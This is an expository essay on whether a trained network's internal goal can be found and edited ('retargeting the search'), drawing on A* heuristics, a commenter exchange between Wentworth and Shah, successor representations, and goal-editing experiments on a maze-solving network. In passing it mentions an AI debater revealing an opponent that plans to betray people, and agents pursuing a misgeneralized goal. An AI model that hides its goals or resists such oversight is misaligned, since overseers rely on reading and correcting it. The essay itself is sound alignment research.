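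Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, prove that under explicit assumptions there is only one way to divide a network's wiring into hidden factors, apart from the order in which the factors are listed. They try to learn an algorithm from the network instead of guessing one and testing it. They assume that the neurons influence one another through a small number of these factors, each of which combines information from some neurons and passes the result on to others. They also assume that every factor has "anchors": at least one neuron that feeds into only that factor, and at least one that responds to only that factor. The division is unique because an anchor's connections show which neurons its factor connects to.

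The factors' values can still be relabelled, but if each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, it can only be rescaled and shifted. In tests on artificial systems with known factors, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in the cases where recovery is theoretically possible up to rescaling.

Saulus and colleagues argue that anchors are plausible in large networks, where some neurons may serve only one concept. Whether networks that plan have them is an empirical question. Even if the set of factors were unique, someone would still have to show that one of the factors is a goal and that the rest use it as a planner would.

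### How much ambiguity is left

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so no restriction on maps will leave exactly one description. But "it goes to the coin" and "it compares the lengths of the routes to the coin" can both be true of the same maze agent, and choosing one over the other would not change how we edit the network.

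Relabelling is also harmless, within limits. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out these limits exactly for a network whose variables are already sorted into groups, one for each concept. Recoding the values within a group, or moving variables around while keeping track of their groups, preserves every causal abstraction that uses those groups. Any reversible change that mixes the groups breaks at least one of these abstractions, though others may survive.

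A circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a redescription mixes variables. The circuit does the child's task with the two pairs of pictures, but it stores only whether the first pair matches and the final answer. These two values determine whether the second pair matches, so a permissive map will recover all the variables of the child's algorithm. But overwriting the stored value for the first pair doesn't change the output, because the circuit computes the final answer directly from the pictures. That computation would have to be rewired for the overwrite to have the effect it has in the algorithm. Similarly, it might be possible to work out a network's goal from its activations even though there is nowhere to write in a new one.

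This kind of ambiguity matters for retargeting, but reasonable restrictions remove much of it. If researchers insist on simple maps, test them on new kinds of input, and check that the network depends on the variables they find, an untrained network should no longer count as performing search. Researchers do not yet routinely apply these standards. *Position* (2026), an audit of interpretability research, reports that even the most explicit paper in its sample did not formally declare the assumptions behind its causal claims.

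No one has proved that such restrictions would leave a single algorithm for a trained network, and the results on small networks suggest that they often would not. The remaining disagreements would most likely be about the goal itself, because interchange interventions can only test goals that the network already has on some input. For example, the hypotheses that the network stores a goal and that it stores a direction may pass all the same tests until someone tries a goal outside that range.

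## How heuristics can carry part of the goal

Search and heuristics are hard to separate even in a program that people wrote and can read. One example is A\*, the route-finding algorithm Wentworth used to explain general-purpose search.

### The two places where A\* uses its goal

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A\* and illustrated it with the shortest road route between two cities. The program keeps a list of cities that it has found a way to but has not yet explored beyond. Each city n on the list gets a score:

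f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from n to the goal. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Take the city with the lowest score off the list, preferring the goal if there is a tie.
2. If that city is the goal, stop and return the route.
3. Otherwise, expand the city: find the roads that lead out of it, score the cities at the other end, and add them to the list.

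Hart and colleagues suggested using the straight-line distance to the goal city as the estimate, since no road can be shorter than that. They proved that A\* returns a shortest route as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. An estimate of zero for every city also meets this condition, but then nothing guides the program towards the goal and it searches in all directions.

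A\* is a search, but it scores each city with a heuristic, an estimate made without working out the rest of the route. Pohl (1970) informally defined a heuristic as any device that makes a search more efficient by restricting the region searched or ordering the search well. On that definition, a heuristic is part of a search rather than an alternative to it.

The goal appears in step 2 and again in the estimate. If the estimate is a formula with the destination as an input, like airline distance, a new destination changes both. But the estimate could be a stored table of distances to one city, much like agent B's scores in the row of squares. If somebody then changed the destination in step 2, the program would test for the new goal while the table still steered it towards the old one.

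### What an outdated estimate costs

Suppose every position has ten ways forward, routes never rejoin after splitting, and every route ends after six steps, so there are a million endpoints, one of which is the goal. The program can also step back the way it came. A perfect estimate gives the exact number of steps to the goal, including steps back.

With a perfect estimate, A\* expands six positions: the start and the five on the way. With an estimate of zero everywhere, it expands all 111,111 positions within five steps of the start, and by then it has put more than a million on its list. An estimate bad enough to rank the goal last would make it go through every position on that list.

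If the goal moves to a different endpoint but the program keeps the estimate that was perfect for the old one, it still goes straight to the old goal. That position fails the test in step 2, and the program then works outwards from the old route. The number of positions it examines before reaching the new goal depends on how far the new route follows the old one.

| Steps the two routes share | Possible new goals | Positions examined first |
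|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 211,111 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 31,111 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 4,111 |
| 3 | 900 | 511 |
| 4 | 90 | 61 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |

If the program can examine only 1,000 positions, it fails for 999,000 of the 999,999 possible new goals. For most of them, it would do better without an estimate.

With unlimited time, the search would find any of the new goals, so in one sense the edit worked. But a program that has to act when its time runs out will often take the most promising option found so far. The old estimate still determines which option that is, so the program would go to the old goal. Someone could therefore find a real search, correctly change its explicit goal, and see no change in behaviour.

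NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring optimization in bits and asking where the bits came from. A process that narrows 2^N candidates down to one has done N bits of optimization, so picking one endpoint out of a million takes about 20 bits. With the perfect estimate, practically all of those bits come from the estimate, and the goal test only confirms the result. With the zero estimate, they all come from the test. Changing the test alone therefore redirects only the optimization that came from the test.

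An outdated estimate can also make the route worse when several routes lead to the goal. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) prove in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** that if A\* may revisit positions when it finds a lower-cost route to them, the extra cost is at most the largest amount by which the estimate exceeds the true remaining cost anywhere on the best route. This limit is small if the estimate is only slightly inaccurate, but it can be large if the estimate measures the distance to the wrong city.

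Real programs use both sorts of estimate. A pattern database, which Futuhi and Sturtevant study for the Rubik's Cube, stores distances to one goal in a simplified version of the puzzle. For example, it can ignore everything except the eight corner pieces, which leaves about 88 million arrangements instead of 4.3 × 10^19. Relabelling the Cube's stickers converts the same table for use with another target pattern. Most problems lack that symmetry, so a new goal requires a new table.

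By contrast, *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes software that trains neural networks to estimate the remaining path cost given the current position and the goal. It can generate a training problem by making random moves from a starting position and deriving a goal from the position they reach, so the network trains on many different goals. Changing the goal then produces a new estimate, though it may be poor if the goal is unlike those in training.

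### The exchange between Wentworth and Shah

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah argued that an AI that can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations cannot compare 10^100 plans and choose the best. It could compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work would then be in coming up with them, and retargeting the final choice would not necessarily help.

Wentworth found this confusing because it seemed to treat all search as brute force, and A\* is a familiar counterexample. Shah answered that A\* was among the algorithms he had in mind. Retargeting it would require changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and he thought good heuristics are extremely specific to both the setting and the goal. He expected them to become even more specialized in more powerful systems. Even someone who knew which goal to give the AI would not know what heuristic to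 put in.

Wentworth replied that a program can generate the heuristic by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the problem trivial, because the solution is then a straight line. The length of that line estimates the path length in the real maze, and the same procedure works for any start and any exit. He added that many heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal.

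Research on automated planning gives both of them some support. According to *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), the strongest heuristics that never overestimate are ones that programs derive from the individual task, with no prior knowledge of the type of problem. This is the kind of general method Wentworth had in mind. But specialization also helps. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), researchers had language models write candidate heuristics for each type of problem, chose the best one on training tasks, and used it on new tasks. These heuristics beat a leading general-purpose heuristic in most of the problem types tested. They are specific to an environment and still work on new tasks in it, which fits Wentworth's second point, although tasks of one type usually have goals of the same general form. Neither result shows what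 happens to a heuristic when somebody swaps in a very different goal.

Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might be imagining. In one, A\* is a subroutine. The rest of the AI chooses useful subgoals, turns each into a search problem with a suitable heuristic, runs A\* on it, and carries out the resulting plan. In the other, the whole AI is an A\* search. Its weights contain a model of the world, a set of high-level actions and a single goal, and the AI takes the first action of whatever plan the search finds.

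He saw a problem with each system. In the first, the part that matters for alignment is the one that chooses the subgoals, and editing the subroutine would not change it. In the second, the search always has the same goal, so training is likely to fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal.

Wentworth said he meant roughly the first system, except that the search would generate its own heuristics or draw on a standard library of them, and would set many of its own subgoals by calling itself. This surprised Shah, because he could not see what the first system's mesa-objective would be and had assumed the second system throughout. He asked whether the plan was to replace whatever decides what to search for with a fixed concept, such as "human values". If that would not cripple the AI, he asked, why had training not already put the concept of reward there?

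Wentworth's answer was to retarget only the "outermost call". That explains where the edit goes but doesn't address the question about training. If training leaves the choice of top-level goals to a changing collection of heuristics, that is some evidence that a single fixed goal would make the system worse at its tasks.

Shah agreed that a network could plausibly learn such an architecture and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He said that recursion was the main thing he had overlooked. His efficiency argument no longer clearly applied. But he still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role, and he was unsure where the AI's concepts would be located in this design. By the end, the disagreement was mostly about which systems training would produce.

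The two also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could do it easily, even with a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already take on many kinds of goals at work and figure out how to achieve them. But he added that most people seldom use this ability and mostly act "out of cache", so a person with one hardwired goal would be quite unlike a normal human.

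### The chess engine and the reply from generality

Another commenter illustrated Shah's point about heuristics with the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search with very specialized heuristics for winning. If someone wanted Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board, they could give the search that objective, but the heuristics for judging whether a position is winning would no longer help it choose moves.

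An endgame table is the extreme case. The Chessprogramming Wiki describes it as working like a dictionary of positions with few pieces left, which gives the result with perfect play, the number of moves to checkmate, and the best move. The engine looks these positions up instead of searching them. Every entry is based on checkmate as the aim, so switching to the pawn objective would mean recomputing the whole table.

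The commenter expected good heuristics to multiply the speed of a search rather than add a little to it, so that general methods "just can't compete". This happens in the six-step example, where each extra step to the goal gives a search with a perfect estimate one more position to examine, but gives a search with no estimate about ten times as many.

Wentworth largely accepted that training on most tasks favours specialization. He replied that highly specialized systems will not be generally intelligent, and that most of the extreme risk comes from systems that are. A system that can handle many kinds of new tasks cannot depend entirely on tables for one objective.

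The objector answered that general systems are much better at some things than others. Humans can pursue almost any aim, but they are far better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. An AI might likewise be able to pursue human values, but less well than the aims it was trained on. A third participant accepted this and thought it mattered only if retargeted AIs had to compete with AIs that hadn't been retargeted. If people could retarget all the relevant AIs, pursuing the right goal inefficiently might be good enough.

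This seems right to me, but it assumes that the retargeted system is merely slow. In the six-step example, a limit of 250,000 positions would be enough to reach every new goal. With a limit of 1,000, a program that acts on its best guess heads for the old goal, which is worse than being slow. A safety case for retargeting would need to show which of these situations the AI is in.

### Why Wentworth expects general-purpose search

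If a network generates heuristics for whatever goal it receives, outdated estimates are much less of a problem. Wentworth's argument that training favours compact, recursive search is one reason to expect such networks. *What's General-Purpose Search* also explains how a search could be both general and efficient.

One of its examples is a trip to the grocery store. A person with a busy week first looks for a free slot in the calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. They might also decide that the trip should come at the end of the day, so that the frozen food does not melt. These constraints rule out most of the possible plans without the person considering them individually.

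"Find the time first" would work just as well when the same person plans a meeting or a holiday. Wentworth thinks heuristics typically carry over between goals like this, because problems in one environment share constraints such as money, time and the laws of physics, and the same few tend to be limiting whatever the goal. A search can also store solutions to subproblems that come up for many goals. People don't agree on whether these count as heuristics. Wentworth says they don't, because they speed up the search without steering it much, but Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter, says they do.

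Thane Ruthenis added an argument that Wentworth called very important. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any they have met, so they cannot have memorized a response. Where failure is fatal, this directly pushes agents towards being able to solve new problems in general, in addition to any preference for compact solutions.

These arguments hold only if the training tasks are varied enough to reward generality and the network can implement the search. Ivan Vendrov thought that the benefit of recursion would mainly apply to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly on their own results. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer can take only a fixed number of sequential steps per prediction, which rules out long searches within a single prediction. A model that writes out its reasoning can get around this limit by using its earlier text as input,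 but then part of the search takes place in the text.

The argument about shared constraints also seems strongest for ordinary subgoals. Calendars and road maps are useful for many purposes, but judging whether a plan serves human values may take heuristics that no other goal required during training.

### Where search ends

So far we have treated the search and its heuristics as separate parts, at least in principle. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and it is judged only on its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world, and every decision along the way counts. Demski was partly responding to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer includes selection but excludes control, however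 powerful the controller.

The two differ by degree, depending on how hard it is to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes almost no effort, the system can check every option and take the best. As evaluation gets harder, the system has to choose more carefully what to check. If it can't check anything, it must produce one good answer straight away, which is control. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* describes a similar spectrum, from systems that work out the best response on the spot to systems that apply a function they learned earlier.

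Search also contains control. Deciding which option to evaluate next is a control problem, since every evaluation uses time that the system cannot get back. A\* uses its estimate to make this choice. A chess program is a controller during the game, and it contains a search that in turn contains something like a controller. Demski tries several ways of distinguishing selection from control, finds exceptions to each, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

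A search inside a network may also be hard to recognize. NicholasKees and janus note that people facing a large problem often search over its constraints instead of its solutions. A chess player might look for threats, since any successful plan has to deal with them. If a network searched over threats in this way, a researcher looking for candidate moves inside it would find none. The goal could be hard to recognize too. In A\*, the goal is a location used to compute the distance estimate, but nobody knows what form it would take in a learned search.

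*Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) breaks different searches into steps to find what they have in common. It lists ten steps: generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing, modifying, merging, splitting, rearranging and selecting options, and "thinking", which means keeping the same options while changing how one considers the input. A\* uses at least generating, evaluating, comparing and selecting. Binary search, which repeatedly discards half of the remaining possibilities, mostly uses eliminating.

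Even these steps can be correctly described in more than one way. For example, merging two options into one gives the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. To cover every reasonable example, Hudson defines search roughly as a process that starts from sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets, and ends by choosing an action. Hudson calls this definition "useless" because it is far too broad to help anyone work out what to look for in a network.

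Hudson suggests instead looking for individual steps of a search, such as evaluating, and working out how they fit together. But Hudson is not very optimistic about this either, and thinks looking for search may not be worth the effort. A network with a limited number of computational steps might only approximate a search by stacking heuristics, and many such processes may have no consistent overall goal for researchers to retarget.

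Wentworth's definition avoids some of this trouble because it requires only that a goal goes in and a good plan comes out, and leaves the internal steps open. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this is too broad. It would include, for example, a standard statistical formula that finds the best-fitting line for any set of data without considering other lines. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested the name "general-purpose planning" instead.

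The broader definition may be more useful for retargeting, because being a search isn't enough for a goal edit to work and isn't obviously necessary. A\* with a stored table is clearly a search, but under a tight limit it usually fails when someone changes its goal. A thermostat doesn't consider any options, yet turning the dial gives it a new target.

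## What a goal edit needs from the network

Retargeting a network does not require search to be unique, either in having one correct description or in existing in one copy. Strictly speaking, it does not require search at all. It requires the following:

- *A goal input.* Some internal variable determines what the system brings about, and people can set it.
- *Intact machinery.* Setting that variable leaves the rest of the network working as before.
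- *Competence.* The network is good enough at achieving the new goal as well as the old one.
- *No second route.* The old goal does not also affect behaviour through some other part of the network.
- *An expressible target.* The network's own concepts are fine enough to state the new goal.

Two people who disagree about whether a network is searching could still agree that it meets all five conditions.

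### Redirecting a goal without search

In the row of five squares, an agent, D, can meet these conditions without ever working out a route. D stores how many visits it would expect to make to each square if it wandered at random from a given square, moving left or right with equal probability and stopping at either end. Visits are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the starting square counts 1, a visit after one step counts 0.9, and a visit after two steps counts 0.81.

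| Starting square | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 | Visits to 4 | Visits to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D also has a reward for each square. To score a square, it multiplies the expected visits in that square's row by the corresponding rewards and adds up the results. It then steps to the neighbour with the higher score.

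With a reward of 1 at square 5 and 0 elsewhere, the scores are the last column of the table, so D walks right from everywhere, like agents A, B and C. If we move the reward to square 1, the scores are the first column, so squares 2, 3 and 4 score 0.60, 0.34 and 0.15, and D walks left from everywhere. We don't have to change any of the stored visits. A reward at square 3 would work too, even if D had never had a goal there.

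The scores for the new goal can be checked by hand. Write v₂, v₃ and v₄ for the scores of the middle squares. Each is 0.9 times the average of its neighbours' scores, and the end squares score 1 and 0:

- v₂ = 0.45 × (1 + v₃)
- v₃ = 0.45 × (v₂ + v₄)
- v₄ = 0.45 × (v₃ + 0)

Substituting the first and last equations into the middle one gives v₃ = 0.2025 / 0.595, or about 0.34, and the other two follow.

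This kind of table is called a successor representation and was introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993). *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulates an agent that uses one in a maze. The agent first explored at random. It was then repeatedly placed at one location, where it received a reward, without walking there from anywhere else. On the next trial from the start, its scores already favored the shortest path to the reward. Computing each score took one round of multiplying and adding, whereas planning with a map would have taken many steps.

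Choosing the better of two neighbours cannot be what makes D editable, even if it counts as a small search, because agent B makes the same kind of choice and its edit failed. An agent can also do without the comparison by storing one move for every combination of current square and goal, then looking up the move for whatever goal it has.

Machine learning researchers build such agents with networks instead of tables. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent with many goals to Kaelbling's 1993 work. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues trained goal-conditioned value functions, which estimate how good a situation is for a given goal, and found that they generalized well to new goals. An agent of this type receives the goal along with the current state at every step, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) explains.

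The same approach works on a physical robot. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to control a humanoid robot with 29 joint movements. The network takes a task vector, a list of numbers that represents the goal. To give the robot a new goal, the researchers compute a new vector from a target pose or a reward, without changing the weights. The robot then pursues that goal with no further training or planning.

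These systems are good evidence that a goal can change without search. But their designers gave them a goal input and trained them on many goals, so they do not show that a network trained on a single goal would develop a goal input by itself.

### What happens when a condition fails

Agent C, which only stores moves, has no goal input. A system can also search extremely well and still lack a usable goal input. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) needed computer opponents for Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every white piece instead of giving checkmate. They used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants, because ordinary Stockfish has no setting for this aim. Programmers can add such a setting to code they can read, but adding one to a trained network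 would mean building a part that training did not produce.

Changing the goal variable might damage the machinery if the variable has a second use. Suppose agent A stored a single number for both its goal and the right-hand end of its map, since both are 5. Changing that number to 1 would move the goal but also shrink the map to one square, so A could no longer plan from square 3. NicholasKees and janus compare this to programming, where a change to one part of a program is less likely to break the others if the parts exchange only a few variables. They expect general-purpose search to be modular in this way because it has to handle changing targets. But other features, such as king safety in a chess network, may be hard to change on their own.

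An agent can have a working goal input and still lack competence. Suppose D had stored the visits it would make by always walking right, rather than those it would make by walking at random. With the reward at square 5, squares 2, 3 and 4 would score 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9, the same as agent B's stored scores. But an agent that always walks right from those squares never reaches square 1. If the reward moved there, all three squares would score 0, and D would have no preference between left and right at squares 3 and 4.

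Russek and colleagues found a similar failure in their maze. An agent learned to reach one reward from two starting points, and then learned that there was a larger reward elsewhere. From one of the starting points, it still headed for the smaller reward because its predictions were still based on its old behavior.

The commenter who raised the Stockfish example under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* expected this to be a serious problem, because finding equally good heuristics for a new goal would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process". They added that a capable AI would do much of its work by building specialized tools, as people do. Like its makers, an AI retargeted to human values would then find it easy to train a powerful tool for something measurable but much harder to train one for human values.

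BFM-Zero deliberately includes a second route for influencing behaviour, besides the task vector. Li and colleagues trained the robot to maximize the reward defined by the task vector, but also to move in a human-like way and avoid penalties, such as those for pushing a joint to its limit. The penalties are the same for every task vector, so their effect remains when the robot is given a new goal, which helps protect it. But an unwanted goal that had affected training in the same way would also remain after an edit to the task vector. Heuristics that still favour the old goal, like the outdated distance estimates in A\*, are another such route.

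The new goal would be inexpressible if D recorded only its expected visits to "an end of the row", without distinguishing the two ends. The expected visits from squares 2, 3 and 4 would be 0.76, 0.68 and 0.76. A reward could make both ends attractive or unattractive, but it could not favour square 1 over square 5. At best, D would walk to the nearest end, which is wrong from square 4 and does not determine a direction from square 3.

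*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems like BFM-Zero. Each state has a list of learned features, and the task vector sets how much each feature counts toward the reward. If some task vector reproduces the new reward exactly, the resulting policy is optimal in theory. Otherwise, researchers usually choose the vector with the smallest average squared error. This can work poorly when only a few states have high rewards, because the fit mostly reflects the other states.

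Tu and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses:

shortfall ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

Here ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the reward for any state, and ‖ΔM‖₁ is the total difference between the agent's visits and an optimal agent's. The loss is therefore zero if the reward is exactly right, or if an inaccurate reward still leads to the same visits.

Choosing the task vector differently, with more weight on keeping high-reward states above low-reward ones, raised one model's success rate on one maze task from 48.1% to 67.3% without any change to the network. So even when people know exactly where the goal input is, success can depend a lot on how well they encode the goal.

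Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised related problems in the comments on Wentworth's proposal. He favours a version of the plan for AIs that people design with an explicit model of the world. People would find concepts in the model and set by hand how much the AI values each one. It is unclear how much value to give each concept, or what happens when the AI meets borderline cases or thinks of plans unlike anything it has seen. Early in training, the AI would not yet have the right concepts. The AI's own intentions may be especially hard to locate, because researchers cannot simply show it an example of an intention and see which neurons respond.

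### When rival descriptions matter

Suppose two engineers read agent D's table. One calls D a planner, because the table summarizes how the squares connect. The other calls it a collection of heuristics, because D never works out a route. They predict the same move for any reward someone writes in, so their disagreement makes no difference to retargeting. Agents A and D also respond identically whenever the goal moves to another square, although they work differently and would respond differently to some other changes, such as a blocked passage in a larger maze.

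Ambiguity is harmful when the descriptions fit everything the system has done so far but imply different results for the edit. For example, the version of D that stores random walks and the version that stores walks to the right behave the same way when the reward is at square 5. When the reward is at square 1, the random-walk version goes left from everywhere and the other gets stuck. Knowing only that D multiplies predicted visits by rewards is not enough to tell which will happen.

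Testing one edit from every square would settle the question. A capable AI is harder to test, because researchers can try only some goals in some situations, and trying out a bad goal could be dangerous. Knowing part of the mechanism can reduce the testing needed. D's scores are weighted sums of rewards, so five tests, each with a reward on a different single square, would be enough to calculate the scores for every possible reward. This inference requires a correct description of how D combines visits and rewards, but other descriptions could be correct too.

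A network may also have no goal input under any description that uses a reasonably simple alignment map. There is then nothing to retarget, and people would have to write a new policy, as with agent C.

### Several copies of the search

If a network contains several copies of the evaluation function, the basic fix is to edit all of them. A transformer may need copies because each layer has its own weights. A search that scores options, improves them and scores them again within one prediction requires training to produce the evaluation function twice. NicholasKees and janus conclude that such a search would be more complex to specify, so training may be less likely to produce it.

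The number of edits needed depends on where the goal is stored. The layers of a transformer all read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. If every copy of the search reads the goal from this channel, a single edit before the first copy could redirect them all, as long as no later layer writes the old goal back. If each copy has the goal fixed in its own weights, each needs its own edit.

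Suppose three copies of agent A's planner vote on every move, and each stores its own goal of square 5. If we change the goal in one copy, the other two outvote it and the agent still walks right. We might wrongly conclude that we had edited the wrong thing. If we change two, the agent walks left and the edit seems complete. But the third copy still stores square 5 as its goal, and if its vote counted for more in some other environment, the agent could head for square 5 again.

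The order of the copies could matter too. NicholasKees and janus mention evidence that transformers tend to find candidate answers in early layers and refine them in later ones, so an unedited copy in a late layer might undo edits made in earlier layers. The copies may also look quite different from one another, since training produced them separately. Finding them all could be difficult, but it is the same task as ruling out a second route for the old goal.

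### Search as a source of competence

The best argument that Wentworth's plan still needs search is that a network without it may not be competent at new goals in large environments. D can store predictions for every goal because its row has only five squares. As Russek and colleagues note, the number of entries in a successor representation is the square of the number of states. That is 25 for the row, but a trillion for a maze with a million positions. A search needs only a map and a goal, and can work out a route once it has the goal.

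A neural network can compress such a table, but this does not remove the limits of storing predictions. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods and describes the trade-off. Stored predictions give quick answers, but only to certain questions. They depend on the policy the agent was following, and they do not carry over if actions start to have different effects. An AI aimed at something like "user intention" would often face questions that nobody anticipated in training.

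Chess gives some evidence of how much this matters. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's choices without an explicit search. It picked Stockfish's favourite move 70.5% of the time on ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of the time on puzzles with combinations of pieces that were missing from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of positions. But on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the rate fell to 2%, and only 13.8% of its moves were among Stockfish's top ten. The goal was still checkmate, so unfamiliar positions were enough to make the network choose badly, and a new goal could take an AI into many unfamiliar situations.

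A theorem gives this argument some further support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that take a goal as an input and succeed at a wide range of goals with up to n successive subgoals. They prove that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can work out approximately how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to some state, P̂ the estimate recovered from the policy, and δ the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then:

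|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible on goals with up to 51 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. There is no such guarantee for agents that are good only at goals they can achieve in one step.

So a network that is competent at many long tasks must have learned a lot about how its environment works, which a search would need to know. But the theorem does not imply that the network searches. A large enough table of moves for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because the moves for different goals together reveal what the actions do.

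The search that provides competence can also run outside the network. When BFM-Zero's first attempt at a pose was poor, Li and colleagues tried many task vectors in a simulator and kept improving on the best ones. This improved the behaviour without changing the weights.

Search may well be the only practical way to pursue very open-ended goals competently. Wentworth's plan would then depend on the network having a search that works well for the new goal. It still would not matter if that search had two equally good descriptions.

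### Working with partial knowledge

To be confident in an edit, researchers need good evidence for all five conditions. Finding the goal input is not enough if the old goal might still affect behavior by another route. This is one reason Rohin Shah prefers schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. Shah pointed out that debate can benefit from much weaker interpretability. Even if the debaters could show only whether particular neurons were active, one might point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens and was probably planning to betray people. Shah thought retargeting "can't use this weaker interpretability at all", but allowed that, on some background assumptions, debate with such weak tools might not reduce the risk of catastrophe either.

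Tools that can read a goal but not change it are also useful. Another commenter suggested that researchers who find the wrong goal in a network could restart training with different settings and check the goal as it forms. They might not have to finish each run, because the goal could become stable well before training ends.

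## Goal edits in small game-playing networks

Researchers have tried several kinds of goal edit on small networks (one to five million weights) that play grid-based games, where it is easy to see what the agent is heading for. Unlike BFM-Zero, none of these networks was designed with a goal input, so any part that works like one must have come from training.

### A maze network with a movable destination

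*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 15-layer network with 3.5 million weights. Other researchers had trained it to find a piece of cheese that was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Training had not distinguished the two goals, as with the maze agent that confused doors with red things.

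Mini and colleagues first checked whether the agent chose between the cheese and the corner at random. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two divide at a "decision square". Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model that used only three distances was right in 82.4%. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when these distances were short. The researchers concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

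The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seems to affect the agent's choice, which is strange because a planner that compared routes would use only the number of steps needed to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues are less sure of this effect than of the effect of walking distance, but if it is real, the choice depends at least partly on a heuristic.

They then looked for activations that track the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at the channels one at a time and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was.

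They tested these eleven channels by overwriting them with activations from another maze, much like an interchange intervention. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mainly by recording where the cheese is, although they must carry some other information too.

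To edit the goal, the researchers picked a square, set the single corresponding activation in one of the eleven channels to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and aimed the agent at every open square in turn. The score for each square is based on the shortest route to it:

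score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps in the route, and each p is the probability that the agent makes the right move at one step, so the score is a kind of average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave a mean score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695.

These scores are per move, not the share of runs in which the agent arrives. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means the agent has a 1.3% chance of making all ten moves without an error, and a score of 0.695 means a 2.6% chance. The agent would arrive more often than this, since it can take a wrong turn and come back.

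The edit also worked much better for some target squares than for others. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the edit worked less well the further the target was from the direct route to the top-right corner. At every distance the researchers measured, though, the agent was more likely to reach the target with the edit than without it. The edit was less effective in larger mazes.

The old attraction to the corner is a second way training still affects behaviour after the edit, and there may be others. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more reliably than any of the edits, so Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track cheese. In the terms used earlier, the network has several copies of its goal information, and the researchers had found only some of them.

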